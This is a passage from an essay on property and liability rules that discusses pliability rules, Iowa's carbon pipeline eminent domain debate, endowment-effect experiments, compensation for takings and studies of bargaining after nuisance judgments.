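In much of daily life, an economist and a Kantian would both tell people to ask first, the economist because asking is easy and the Kantian because the thing belongs to someone else. Their advice differs when two people can easily talk but may fail to agree. Ayres and Talley showed that letting one of them take at a set price can sometimes produce more total value in that situation, but for a Kantian the extra value doesn't entitle the taker to go ahead without consent.

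The purpose of payment also affects whether the holder may resist a taking. Coleman and Kraus note that if payment is a condition of taking, the holder may not obstruct a taker who is ready to pay. If payment is only redress for a taking, the holder may try to prevent it, for example by locking the door.

Coleman and Kraus argue that punitive damages, such as those in *Jacque*, make sense only if paying for a loss doesn't always make the taking legitimate. But Calabresi and Melamed also wanted an extra penalty, to stop thieves from turning property rules into liability rules, so punitive damages don't prove the Kantian view.

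The two reasons can support different amounts of punishment. Suppose an offender gains $100 if they escape, which happens three times in four. Their expected gain is $75, so being caught must cost them at least $300 to deter them. If compensation, disgrace and the costs of the trial come to $150, and a punishment in proportion to the harm adds $100, the total of $250 is too little to deter them. Nozick presents this gap as a difficulty for theories that limit punishment to what an offender deserves.

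Whether a taker who has paid still owes an apology is less clear. If payment was a condition of taking, the taker has nothing to apologise for. If it was redress, Coleman and Kraus say, compensating someone for a loss doesn't right the wrong that caused it, so the taker may still owe an apology. Ripstein says that, in law, damages do make it as if the wrong had never happened, though he doesn't deny that suffering and loss matter in other ways.

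The two orders in *Boomer* show how the distinction can affect people living with a continuing harm. The trial judge's award served as redress, because it left the neighbours free to sue over any further dust, while the appeal court's single payment was a condition of taking. Judge Jasen complained that this payment licensed a wrong. Ripstein could have made the same complaint, since he thinks damages should never do that.

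## Rules that switch between consent and compensation

The neighbours in *Boomer* asked for an injunction and received damages. Bell and Parchomovsky (2002), in *Pliability Rules*, suggest that the court might have granted both in turn, letting the cement plant pay damages and keep running for five years before the injunction became absolute. The workers would have kept their jobs during those years, and the neighbours would then have had either clean air or a price they had agreed to.

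Bell and Parchomovsky call this a *pliability rule*, a blend of "property" and "liability". Such a rule protects an entitlement in one way until a stated event, the trigger, occurs, and in another way afterwards. In the *Boomer* proposal, the entitlement is protected by damages until the end of the fifth year and by an injunction after that.

Bell and Parchomovsky think earlier scholars overlooked such rules because they considered each entitlement at a single moment. Bell and Parchomovsky recommend switching when circumstances are likely to change, when the law has conflicting aims, or when a property rule and a liability rule each have limitations.

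A switch can also bring back the holdout problem that led Bergan to reject an 18-month deadline in *Boomer*. A five-year deadline would only have postponed the problem unless someone invented better dust control in the meantime.

### The kinds of pliability rule

Most of Bell and Parchomovsky's examples are much older than the name.

| Kind | Protection at first | Trigger | Protection afterwards | Example |
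|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Property rule | An acquirer takes over the company | Liability rule | Minority shareholders |
| "Loperty" | Liability rule | Five years pass | Property rule | The proposal for *Boomer* |
| Zero order | Property rule | The term ends | None, so anyone may use it free | Patents and copyrights |
| Title shifting | Property rule for the owner | Someone else openly occupies the land for a period set by law | Property rule for the occupier | Adverse possession |
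| Multiple stage | Property rule for the owner | The government declares a public use | Liability rule, then a property rule for the new owner | Eminent domain |
| Simultaneous | Property rule against most people, liability rule against some | None | No change | Mill acts |

In the simplest case, an acquirer that has gained control of a company can force out the remaining shareholders (a *freezeout*). They may accept the acquirer's price or ask a court to set one, but they can no longer refuse to sell.

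Simultaneous rules don't change over time. The mill acts applied only to mill builders, so anyone else who wanted to use a field still needed the owner's consent.

### What a trigger should pick out

A good trigger coincides with a change in the facts that favour consent or compensation. In a freezeout, the trigger occurs when a holdout is likely, since a few shareholders could otherwise demand a large payment for letting the merger go ahead. In antitrust law, the trigger is monopoly power, and the owner of an essential facility, such as the only railway bridge into a city, must sometimes open it to rivals at a reasonable price. In *Vincent*, the trigger was an emergency. The shipowner could use the dock without permission and pay compensation, but only while the storm lasted.

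Some triggers are easier to observe. A patent lasts 20 years whether the inventor recovered the cost of the research in two years or never did. The expiry date is a crude measure of when the inventor has been rewarded enough, but everyone knows it in advance. An owner's neglect triggers adverse possession, so the owner can prevent it by paying attention to the land.

Eminent domain requires a public use, but Bell (2009), in *Private Takings*, thinks this is the wrong test. Bell would allow a forced sale if the taker is the better owner, for reasons of efficiency or justice, and something prevents a voluntary sale. A government that wants a valley for a reservoir faces a bilateral monopoly if one person owns it, and possible holdouts if many people do. But a public use can exist without either problem, as when a city needs a van for its parks department and can buy one from any dealer.

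American courts also interpret public use loosely. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take private homes for a plan that would transfer much of the land to developers for offices. Bell argues that having to pay compensation doesn't make up for a poor trigger, because officials don't weigh costs and benefits as a private buyer would, and courts usually award only the market price. Bell would therefore sometimes let private companies take property directly, if the two conditions hold. Hylton is more content with the existing switch because he thinks bargains over such land fail often enough to justify it.

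### A pipeline across a hundred farms

Pipelines are a natural case for switching from consent to compensation, because the buyer needs a continuous strip of land. In *Tender Offer Taking*, Bernstein (2022) quotes Fennell's remark that "every individual landowner along that route enjoys monopoly power".

Suppose a pipeline must cross 100 farms. The right to cross each farm has a market price of $10,000, and every farmer would accept $11,000. The pipeline is worth $2 million to the company after construction costs, so it would create a gain of $900,000.

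If every farmer has a permanent veto, the last one to sell is in the same strong position as the last owner at Guidacres, and the company would pay up to $2 million for that farm. If the two split the gain equally, the last farmer gets $1,005,500. The 99th farmer knows that the company expects to keep $994,500 once it owns 99 farms, and bargains for half the gain from selling, so the price is $502,750. If we repeat this calculation back to the 93rd farm, buying it is worth only about $4,700 to the company, less than half the lowest price the farmer would accept. A company that can foresee this won't buy the first farm.

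Now suppose the veto lasts only until the company has bought 90 farms. It may then take the other ten for $12,500 each, a 25% premium over the market price. The last farmer can no longer ask for a million dollars. The 90th can't either, because once the company owns 89 farms, it needs only one of the 11 remaining farmers to sell. If one asks for $50,000, the company can try another.

The threshold also raises early sellers' asking prices. A farmer who is sure the company will reach 90 won't accept $11,000 today, since waiting will bring $12,500. A farmer who thinks the chance is only even, and expects no second offer, will accept $11,750. If every farmer is sure, the whole route costs about $1.25 million. The company gains $750,000 and each farmer gains $1,500.

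In practice, the official price for ten farms becomes the price for all 100. A 50% premium would raise the route's cost to $1.5 million, and a 100% premium would use up the $2 million.

This works well because the farmers all value their land alike. Suppose instead that 15 of them are so attached to their farms that they would want $80,000 each. The pipeline would then cost the farmers $2,135,000 in total, which is more than it is worth, so nobody should build it, and with a permanent veto nobody would. With the 90% threshold, the company buys the 85 cheaper farms and offers $13,000 to each of the first five of the other 15 farmers to sign.

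Each of the 15 would prefer to stop the pipeline, but one farmer's refusal matters only if exactly four others sign. If more sign, a farmer who refused gets $12,500 instead of $13,000. If fewer sign, the company can't build the pipeline anyway, and signing does a farmer little harm. The threshold prevents a lone holdout from blocking the pipeline, but unless the 15 trust one another, five may well sign for fear of being left with the lower payment. The company then makes nearly $750,000, while each of the 15 loses about $67,000.

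A vote avoids this race. For redevelopment projects, the Mercatus Center proposes that owners form an association to bargain with the developer, and accept an offer for the whole neighbourhood only if a large supermajority votes for it. If the farmers voted on a single price for everybody and 90 votes were needed, the 15 could vote no without risking a worse price than their neighbours, and the offer would fail with 85 votes. But if only five farmers were strongly attached to their land, the other 95 could outvote them.

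### Ninety per cent in Iowa

Iowa's legislature considered a switch of this kind in 2023, when Summit Carbon Solutions wanted to build a pipeline for carbon dioxide captured from ethanol plants. *House File 565* (2023) would have withheld eminent domain from such a company until it had acquired 90% of the route miles through voluntary or existing easements (rights to use a strip of someone else's land). According to Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa House approves eminent domain rules for carbon capture pipelines* (2023), the House passed an amended version 73 to 20. Summit already had agreements for nearly 70% of the route.

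The bill's lead sponsor, Steven Holt, thought the company should not have eminent domain at all, but chose the threshold as a compromise that might become law. One opponent, Chuck Isenhart, said legislators who saw no public merit in the pipelines should ban them. Otherwise, he predicted, the few landowners who held out would come under siege. The example of the 15 farmers supports his prediction, though the pressure might come from the company's offers rather than from angry neighbours.

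The bill never became law, and later proposals dropped the numerical threshold. In January 2026 the House voted 64 to 28 to ban eminent domain for the pipeline completely (Hanson, 2026, *House passes ban on eminent domain use for carbon pipeline*). According to The Gazette, Senate Republicans preferred a rule under which a company would have had to "diligently exhaust" the alternatives before using eminent domain, and give clear and convincing evidence that it had done so.

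The Senate's test comes closer to measuring what matters, which is whether bargaining has failed. But neither side can tell in advance when a company has been diligent enough, so a landowner who refuses an offer doesn't know whether the veto still holds. Everyone can see when a company reaches 90%, but that doesn't show whether the remaining owners are bluffing or really want to keep their land. In June 2026 the state's Democratic chair, Hart (2026), blamed Republicans in *Political Voices* for failing to deliver a law. The pipeline's legal status was still unresolved in September, according to Beamer (2026) in *What's Next for Summit's Carbon 'Pipeline to Nowhere'?*.

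### Manoeuvring around the trigger

When a veto depends on a numerical threshold, both sides have a reason to manipulate the count. House File 565 measured consent by miles of route rather than by number of owners. If 50 large farms cover 90 miles of a 100-mile route and 50 small plots cover the other ten, a company can reach the threshold without the consent of any small owner. It could also raise its percentage by lengthening the route across land where it already has easements. On the other side, any 11 farmers in the pipeline example who agree to act together recover the veto that each of them lost, and can demand a large share of the company's gain.

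Bell accepts that takings need policing against abuse, but denies that putting the government in charge is the best way to do it, because companies can lobby officials to take land for them. Lobbying can also change a fixed date. Rule (2021), in *Entitlement-Shifting Rules*, lists the extension of existing copyrights among changes that benefit special interests.

Manoeuvring to meet or avoid a trigger is sometimes desirable. Bell and Parchomovsky describe adverse possession as making an owner's protection depend on vigilance, so an owner who inspects the land to keep it does what the rule encourages. The pipeline threshold likewise gives the company a reason to make 90 acceptable offers before it takes anything. A trigger is worse when a party can satisfy it without doing anything useful, as with the longer route.

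### Uncertainty and investment

Owners may invest less if they expect to lose their veto later. Marchesiani and Nosal studied this in a 2014 working paper, also called *Private Takings*, which models a developer who buys parcels one at a time. In the model, forced sales end the holdout problem but leave landowners with no bargaining power, which makes their investments less efficient. Eminent domain does better than voluntary purchase only when the holdout problem is severe, which happens only if the developer has very little bargaining power. A different policy, one that prevents holdouts without changing anyone's bargaining power, always does better than eminent domain. A legislature that followed this result would hesitate to switch to forced sales merely because a project needs many parcels.

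Uncertainty can discourage takers as well. In 2025, Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, vetoed House File 565, a bill on eminent domain. Bloomberg Government's *Iowa Lawmakers Weigh Eminent Domain for Carbon Dioxide Pipeline* quotes her message, which said the bill threatened the state's reputation as a safe place to invest. The bill would have applied to permit applications filed since July 2021, so it could have changed the rules for a company that had already begun buying.

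Bell's account suggests an answer, because under a typical pliability rule people know about the switch from the beginning. An inventor knows from the start that the patent will expire, and can decide whether the research is worth doing. Bell admits that eminent domain is an exception, because homeowners have no particular reason to expect it. The answer therefore works for a pipeline threshold that legislators adopt before anyone plans a route, but not for one they adopt halfway through.

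Owners could also agree to the switch in advance. In *Property and Precaution* (2011), Fennell considers owners who give up their veto early to make later conflicts easier to settle. A farmer might, for example, take $500 now for promising to sell at $12,500 if 89 others make the same promise. That farmer has agreed to both the trigger and the price, whereas a threshold imposed by law would bind the last ten farmers without their agreement to either.

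### A new kind of rule, or a new name?

Lawyers knew that patents expire and that governments can take land long before the term "pliability rules" existed. The category may also be too broad to be useful. Wangenheim and Gomez (2015), in *Conflicts of Entitlements in Property Law*, treat ordinary negligence as a switch between two rules. An injurer who falls short of the standard of due care must pay the victim, and one who meets it need not. If negligence counts as a pliability rule, a great many other conditional rules could too.

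Rule objects that calling adverse possession "pliability" confuses a change in who holds the entitlement with a change in how the law protects it. An adverse possessor gets the land without paying, so the law has transferred the entitlement. Rule would keep "pliability" for switches between property and liability rules. The distinction matters to the former owner, and it suggests a possible reform in which the occupier would get the land but have to pay for it.

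Bell and Parchomovsky answer the objection that pliability rules are only a redescription. They argue that these rules have their own effects on incentives and distribution, and that grouping them suggests ways to improve patents and eminent domain. The pipeline example supports the first claim. The first farmer to receive an offer has the same full veto as under an ordinary property rule, but asks for $12,500 instead of $11,000 because of what will happen after the 90th sale.

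## How far compensation falls short of the loss

In the pipeline example, a price 25% above the market was enough for 85 farmers but left the other 15 short by tens of thousands of dollars. Supporters of requiring consent expect real takings to produce many losers like those 15. Whether higher damages would help them depends on which of their losses went uncompensated, since money can make up for some losses more easily than others.

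### What the market price leaves out

Suppose a town takes a house with a market price of $200,000 and pays the owner exactly that. The site is worth $305,000 to the town.

| What the payment leaves out | Amount | How an official could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Features that suit this owner but few buyers, such as a workshop | $10,000 | With difficulty |
| Attachment to the house and the street | $20,000 | Only by asking the owner, who has a reason to exaggerate |
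| Moving and legal costs | $15,000 | From receipts |
| Half of the town's gain, which the owner might have won by bargaining | $30,000 | Only by learning what the site is worth to the town |
| Having no say | Unknown | Perhaps not at all |

The first three rows total $45,000, so the owner needs $245,000 to be as well off as before. The payment is $75,000 less than a fair bargain would have brought. Nozick would count the extra $30,000 as part of the owner's complaint. Economists usually don't, because a set price of $275,000 would turn away a taker who valued the site at $260,000, even though that taker could pay the owner's full loss and still gain.

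The market price is an especially poor measure of owners' losses when a project needs adjoining plots, as Munch (1976) explains in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*. Owners who are ready to move set the market price. A buyer who wants 50 houses scattered across a city can buy them all from such owners, but a buyer who wants 50 in a row must also deal with owners who did not plan to sell. The longer the row, the more likely it is to include someone who values their house far above the market price. Officials who pay everyone the market price will therefore underestimate the cost of large projects and build too many of them. Munch adds that this error is greatest where owners differ most in how much they value their property, which is also where voluntary purchase is hardest.

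### Asking prices and offers

A court could measure what a thing is worth to its holder by what the holder would accept for it or by what the holder would pay to get it. Standard economic theory treats the two amounts as nearly equal when the thing is a small part of the holder's wealth. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) found that they can be far apart.

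In one experiment, 44 Cornell students first traded tokens that each student could redeem for a stated sum of cash. The number of trades matched what the theory predicted. The experimenters then gave every second student a coffee mug that cost $6 at the university bookstore. Because chance had decided who got a mug, about half the mugs, or 11, should have changed hands. Only about two did in each of four rounds. The median seller asked more than twice what the median buyer offered, and the gap didn't shrink with practice.

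Some readers suspected the students were bluffing to influence the price. In a later version with 59 students, the experimenters therefore drew the price at random, so nobody could gain by misstating a value. The median seller still asked $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

Another version added "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether to receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers faced the same choice, to go home with either a mug or cash. Yet the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median chooser only $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay. Kahneman and his colleagues concluded that people were mainly reluctant to give up what they had, rather than to spend money, a reluctance economists call the *endowment effect*.

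The gap between what people would accept to give up a right and what they would pay to acquire it makes "the holder's value" ambiguous. Suppose that neighbours would ask $7 million to put up with a factory's smoke if they had a right to clean air, but would pay only $3 million to stop it if the factory had the right to pollute. The factory gains $5 million from polluting, so the smoke costs more than it is worth if the neighbours start with the right, but less if the factory does. A judge can't find the efficient result by asking what clean air is worth to the neighbours, because the answer depends on who already has the right.

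Compensation meant to leave holders no worse off has to match their reservation price, the least they would accept to sell. But what an owner once paid for a house, or would now pay for a similar one, is evidence only of what the owner is willing to pay, which is lower.

### Is the gap real?

The economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap came from how experimenters asked their questions. People are used to asking high prices when they sell and offering low ones when they buy, and may do so even where it can't help them. Plott and Zeiler first reproduced the gap with a procedure like the original. Then they trained people in how the pricing worked, paid them for practice rounds and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. *Against Endowment Theory*, an article aimed at legal scholars, concludes from such results that the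 evidence for an effect of mere ownership is weak at best.

The token markets only partly answer this criticism. They suggest that students understood the trading rules, but each student knew exactly how much a token was worth. A student who isn't sure what a mug is worth may rely on a habit of haggling or on the mug's price in the shop.

The gap between selling and buying prices has been harder to explain away for lottery tickets. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) asked 4,000 American adults, in representative samples, to price tickets as both sellers and buyers, with real money at stake. On average, people asked 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. For a ticket with an even chance of $10 or nothing, that would be $4.50 and $3.40.

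The mean ratio of people's asking prices to their offers was 2.07, but the median was only 1.18, because a minority with very large gaps pulled up the mean. While 58% of people asked more than they offered, 30% asked less, though that second figure could be as low as 15%, depending on how one rounds the answers. Chapman and colleagues also re-examined five lotteries from an earlier study by Isoni, Loomes and Sugden and found mean ratios between 1.11 and 2.19 and medians between 1 and 1.33.

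The survey found little or no relation between what a person would pay for a ticket and what that person would demand for it. People who offered a lot were no more likely than others to demand a lot. This suggests that a court could not reliably work out the asking price by multiplying what a person would pay by some standard factor.

A court also cannot take the factor from research on *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses count for about 1.96 times as much as gains. This does not mean that the law should roughly double its awards, because in the surveys by Chapman and colleagues, the people most averse to losses in gambles were not the ones with the largest gaps between asking price and offer.

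None of these experiments measures what a family loses with its home. If Plott and Zeiler are right, a person doesn't value a mug more just because an experimenter has handed it over. But an owner who chose a house, altered it and has lived in it for 20 years may still value it above its market price.

### Attachment and the right to refuse

The students with mugs could always refuse to sell, so those experiments tested ownership under a property rule. Rachlinski and Jourden (1998), in *Remedies and the Psychology of Ownership*, asked whether people feel the same way about a right that others may override for a price.

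In one experiment, 804 business students at the University of Illinois each read one of two stories. In one, a land trust owned a pond where rare birds nested, and a helicopter company was driving the birds away. In the other, a small biotechnology firm needed a rare Hawaiian plant to make a pesticide. Some students read that they already had the right to protect the pond or use the plant and could sell that right, while others read that they could buy it. In some versions the remedy was an injunction, and in others it was damages, set either so high that the other company probably wouldn't pay them or so low that it probably would.

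The students marked how willing they were to sell or buy on a five-point scale, without naming prices. Under an injunction, those who had the right valued it 0.59 points more than those who could buy it. Under low damages the difference was only 0.09, and under high damages there was none. The students with the plant story also had to make a definite choice:

| Remedy | Kept the plant when they had it | Bought it when they didn't | Difference in percentage points |
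|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | 87.8% | 70.7% | +17.1 |
| High damages | 64.6% | 78.4% | −13.8 |
| Low damages | 67.5% | 65.0% | +2.5 |

Rachlinski and Jourden infer that the power to refuse is a large part of what makes people feel a thing is theirs. They use this to explain why the neighbours in *Boomer* spent time and money on an appeal after winning damages. They call the trial court's decision a "psychological insult" and argue that the neighbours objected to the kind of remedy, not its size. The appeal isn't conclusive evidence of this, because an injunction would also have let the neighbours demand far more money.

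If the finding holds outside the classroom, the shortfall depends partly on what people expected. People who have always known that others can take something and pay for it may never become as attached to it. The loss is greatest when a court takes away a veto that people had relied on, as in *Boomer*, where New York's settled rule had entitled the plaintiffs to an injunction.

Rachlinski and Jourden see that this could support either side. One could favour damages because they weaken an attachment that hinders trade, or argue that the law should respect people's attachments instead of trying to weaken them.

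The experiment has several weaknesses. Nobody gave up anything real. Students with an injunction were more certain of keeping the right, so certainty may have mattered more than the power to refuse. The reversal under high damages in the plant story is hard to explain. Bar-Gill and Engel (2017), in *How to Protect Entitlements*, add that both stories set profit against the environment, which may explain some of the reluctance to sell.

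In Bar-Gill and Engel's experiment, 190 participants in Hamburg bargained over a plain token that one could take from the other. Some takers wanted more money to leave the token alone when the damages were higher. Their explanation is that compensation makes a taking seem more acceptable, so the taker has less reason to hold back.

### What governments have paid

Studies of eminent domain provide evidence from real takings, but they compare payments with the market value of the property, not with what the owners lost. Market value itself has to be estimated, because the owners did not sell these properties on the market.

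Munch studied three urban renewal projects in Chicago between 1962 and 1970, using ordinary sales in similar neighbourhoods to estimate what each property would have fetched. On average the city paid 1.39 times the estimate, but cheap properties did much worse than expensive ones. An owner with a $7,000 property got about $5,000, one with a $13,000 property roughly broke even, and one with a $40,000 property might get two or three times its value. (The last figure lies at the edge of the data, since no property in the sample had an estimated value above $38,600.)

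Munch attributes the pattern to legal costs. Even a case over cheap land takes a minimum number of hours in court, so a lawyer can cost too much for the owner. The city had to use its own lawyers and get at least two appraisals in every case, and it could deal with several similar properties at once. It therefore outspent the owners of cheap land, while owners of expensive land could afford to outspend the city. The pattern was steeper in court than in settlements, as we would expect if legal costs caused it, though Munch couldn't firmly rule out that it was equally steep in both.

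The threat of a taking can also lower a property's market price before the city pays for it. Tenants may avoid a building the city is about to take, and its owner has less reason to repair it. The courts were supposed to award the market value on the day the city filed its case, and the city chose when to file.

Later evidence from New York City doesn't show the same pattern. *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (Chang 2010) used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners settled with the city between 1990 and 2002. More than half the owners received less than market value, about 40% received more, and under 10% received roughly market value. Many payments were below 50% or above 150% of market value. Chang found no link between the level of compensation and property value or anything else in the data, and blamed the discrepancies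 on inaccurate and easily biased appraisals.

In *An Empirical Study of Court-Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (2011), Chang reports that judges usually sided with the city when owners went to court over compensation. In all 27 cases where Chang could estimate the property's market value, the owner had claimed more than the estimate.

Random errors in compensation, like New York's, may cancel out over many takings, but errors like Chicago's don't, and they steer projects towards people who own cheap land.

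The shortfall may in some cases be smaller than these figures imply. Garnett notes that American authorities often have to pay relocation assistance on top of the price, and that they sometimes settle above the market, as in a case study of land acquired for an Indiana factory. Authorities may also avoid taking the places people care about most. In the 1950s, planners apparently rerouted Chicago's freeways to spare Catholic churches. Levine-Schnur and Wagner, in *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*, use 29 years of takings in New York City to dispute the assumption that only formal legal limits will keep local governments from aggressive takings. But such political restraint protects a parish better than it protects a single owner who is attached to their property.

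### A premium for everyone

After the Supreme Court's decision in *Kelo*, several states increased the compensation for a taking. Michigan's voters amended the state constitution in 2006 to require at least 125% of market value for a person's main home. Missouri also set 125% for homes, and 150% for property that the same family has owned for at least 50 years. When the land will go to another private owner, Indiana requires 150% for owner-occupied homes and 125% for farmland. Chang says legislatures made such changes without empirical grounds.

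A uniform premium overpays some owners and underpays others. Suppose a project needs three houses, each with a market price of $200,000. Their owners would need $205,000, $250,000 and $400,000 to be as well off as before.

| Payment as a share of market price | First owner | Second owner | Third owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$5,000 | −$50,000 | −$200,000 |
| 125% | +$45,000 | $0 | −$150,000 |
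| 142.5% | +$80,000 | +$35,000 | −$115,000 |
| 200% | +$195,000 | +$150,000 | $0 |

At 142.5%, the payments add up to $855,000, which is what the three owners lose. A town that needs all three houses will then go ahead only if the project is worth more than that. Supporters of higher damages therefore have a good answer on efficiency, as long as the taker can't pick out the houses that the formula underprices. But the third owner is still $115,000 short, and the first has profited from the other two owners' attachment to their homes.

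Only a 200% payment fully compensates all three, and it raises the price to $1.2 million. A project worth $1 million would then not go ahead, even though it is worth $145,000 more than everyone's combined losses.

Missouri's 50-year rule is meant to reduce this problem by paying more where attachment is likely to be strong. The rule is cheap to administer and eligibility is hard to fake, but someone who has spent 40 years in a house gets nothing extra. Letting owners declare their own prices would account for more of the differences between them, but it would tax them for their attachment.

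A percentage premium also carries over any error in the appraisal. If Chicago had added 25% to its $5,000 payment for a $7,000 property, the owner would have received $6,250, still less than the market price. Better appraisals and help with legal fees would do more for such an owner than a premium would.

Higher damages can cover an owner's moving and legal costs almost completely, but can cover owners' attachment to their property only on average. A premium can also stand in for a share of the taker's gain. It is less clear that a larger sum makes up for having no say in the taking. In Rachlinski and Jourden's experiment, students didn't show the same attachment under high damages as under an injunction. However, they were judging their own willingness to trade, not how wronged they would feel.

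### Measuring the shortfall

To measure the shortfall, researchers would need to know the price owners would have accepted for their property, not only its market price. The best figure would come from owners who didn't know that anyone needed their land in particular, because owners who know about a project have a reason to hold out for more. An owner who turned down $240,000 from an ordinary buyer and later received $200,000 in a taking lost at least $40,000.

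Governments could measure how much compensation owners require when buying property they don't strictly need, such as houses on a flood plain. If they offered randomly chosen owners 100%, 125% or 150% of market value, with a real right to refuse, the share who accepted at each level would show how many owners that price satisfies. Researchers would have to adjust the result for flood risk, and owners would have to believe that no better offer was coming.

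The loss from having no say is harder to isolate. A study could compare owners who sold voluntarily with owners of similar houses who were forced to sell at the same price, and ask both groups some years later whether they would accept that price again.

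## Do people bargain around a veto?

When Calabresi and Melamed argue for a property rule between two neighbours, they assume that a sale will correct a judge's mistake. Suppose a court lets a homeowner silence a workshop, even though making noise is worth more to the workshop's owner than quiet is to the homeowner. If the workshop's owner doesn't then buy the right to carry on, the mistake goes uncorrected.

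### Twenty nuisance cases

Economists had mostly guessed at what people do after a judgment. In *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, Farnsworth (1999) studied 20 nuisance cases in which the court had clearly given the right to one side under a property rule. He chose disputes that looked easy to bargain over, with few parties and a single issue. All had gone to appeal. He asked the lawyers whether the parties had bargained after the judgment, and whether they would have done so if the other side had won.

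The parties did not bargain after judgment in any of the 20 cases, and usually neither side tried. None of the lawyers thought the opposite ruling would have led to a bargain.

The lawyers gave two main reasons. Many of the parties had come to hate each other, and many did not think of their rights as something to exchange for cash. Some losers saw an offer to the winner as a bribe. Farnsworth compares them to a filmgoer who could pay noisy people in the next row to be quiet. Few people would, because paying seems to concede that the others had a right to talk.

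Suppose quiet is worth $20,000 to the homeowner, and the workshop would pay up to $30,000 to keep its machines running. Strangers could agree on any price in between. But after years in court, the two owners dislike each other so much that the homeowner wants another $8,000 to make a deal and the workshop's owner will pay $5,000 less. The lowest acceptable price is now $28,000 and the highest offer is $25,000, so there is no deal. The homeowner can't sell to anyone else, because only the workshop wants this right.

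Critics have questioned how far these cases represent other disputes. According to Shmueli, in *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi*, Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison objected that people who fight all the way to an appeal may be unusually bitter or averse to bargaining. The sample is also small. Even if one winner in ten sold the right, 20 randomly chosen cases would have a 12% chance of including no sales. Farnsworth accepts that people who settle early may behave differently, but replies that Coase's own example was neighbours who litigate to judgment.

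There may also have been nothing to sell, because the courts had already given each right to the side that valued it more. If so, the opposite rulings would have been inefficient, and sales should have followed them. In answer to Farnsworth's second question, the lawyers said no sales would have followed, though they were guessing about rulings that never happened. There is also little sign that judges choose remedies with later bargains in mind. In *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, Farnsworth reports an informal survey of 70 American judges. Three could state Coase's theorem accurately, and none thought it had ever influenced a decision.

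Bargains can fail without hatred too. Farnsworth describes an Illinois programme, analysed by John Donohue, that randomly divided unemployed workers into two groups. In one group, a worker who found a job and kept it for four months received $500, and in the other, the employer received the money. A worker and an employer who bargained freely could share the $500 either way, so the two versions should have had the same effect. But people claimed the money far more often when it went to the worker. An applicant who offers an employer $500 for a job may worry about how the offer will look.

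Some neighbours resolve disputes without starting from their legal rights. Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, about cattle that strayed onto other people's land, another of Coase's examples. They settled these disputes by local norms of neighbourliness and kept mental accounts of who owed whom, which may work well but doesn't involve selling a veto.

### Is hatred a cost or a preference?

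The homeowner and the workshop have missed a gain of $10,000 if we treat their dislike as an obstacle, like the cost of finding the other side. But if we count it as part of what they want, the right is worth $28,000 to the homeowner and only $25,000 to the workshop, so nothing is wasted when the homeowner keeps it.

The legal scholar Eric Posner treats enmity more as an obstacle to bargaining, and would have courts award damages when a defendant's behaviour has made the two sides enemies. In *The Economics of Enmity*, Farnsworth answers that courts should usually ignore hatred when they choose a remedy. Farnsworth argues that anger at a wrong can be justified, that judges can't easily tell justified anger from spite, and that the risk of making an enemy who will never sell gives people a reason to cooperate before a quarrel starts. Farnsworth would make exceptions where the hatred clearly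 offends public policy or places large burdens on courts or innocent third parties.

His answer defends the injunction but weakens the usual economic argument for it. A judge who grants an injunction because the parties can easily trade it is relying on a sale that the lawyers in Farnsworth's study did not expect.

### Buying a husband's consent to divorce

Shmueli describes bitter enemies who do bargain. Under Jewish law, a marriage ends only when the husband gives his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce, of his own free will. A rabbinical court can order him to give it, but can't dissolve the marriage itself. The husband therefore has a veto, and some husbands try to sell it. In Shmueli's illustration, a husband demands his wife's half of a $270,000 apartment plus $50,000 in cash, a total of $185,000.

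Some wives have sued in civil court for the harm that the refusal causes. A wife who wins damages can offer to give them up in return for the *get*. Shmueli relies on Amihai Radzyner's study of 11 Israeli cases in which rabbinical judges refused to arrange a divorce while the civil claim stood, because a *get* given under financial pressure may be invalid. The husband gave the *get* anyway in ten of the 11, but in some of those ten he also paid the damages, so the couple had not traded one for the other. The study shows that such trades are possible between people who detest each other, but 11 cases can't show how common they are.

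Shmueli points to two differences that may explain why these couples bargain when the neighbours didn't. The spouses are usually also in dispute over property, children and support, so one judgment seldom ends their dealings. The wife also has no substitute for what she wants, whereas someone who can't bear a neighbour's noise can move away. Shmueli rejects several other explanations, such as strong emotions and the lack of other buyers, because they fit both groups equally well.

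Refusing to bargain also costs the husband more as time passes. Israeli courts generally award damages for each month or year he refuses, and his wife can sue again for later periods. A neighbour with an injunction pays nothing extra for refusing to sell it. This seems the most important difference, and it limits what we can conclude from the divorce cases. The husband gave up his veto after a civil court had made it expensive to keep, not simply because someone else valued it more.

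In a conversation published with Shmueli's article, Calabresi suggests that the law can use this deliberately. It sometimes orders people to negotiate, as in labour disputes, but people who attend only because they were ordered to can refuse every offer. Those who come because they would lose too much by staying away may be more willing to agree.

### Strangers with playing cards

Laboratory experiments test whether people can bargain over a right when they have little history and no grudge between them. Croson and Johnston (2000), in *Experimental Results on Bargaining Under Alternative Property Rights Regimes*, had 244 students at the University of Pennsylvania play a card game in pairs. The buyer's card was always an eight, which both players could see, while the holder drew a four, a six or a ten and kept it hidden. Each card was worth its number in dollars to the player who had it. The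 buyer could either offer to buy the holder's right or try to take it. If the holder refused an offer, the amounts at stake halved, and the buyer could then try to take the right or give up and receive 50 cents.

The four versions differed in what happened when a buyer took without consent:

| If the buyer took at once | Buyers who made an offer first | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
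| The holder always won (a veto) | 90% | $3.80 | 81% |
| The buyer won but paid $6.67, the holder's average value | 99% | $3.96 | 88% |
| The higher card won | 17% | – | – |
| The higher card often lost, as with an unreliable court | 59% | $3.54 | 56% |

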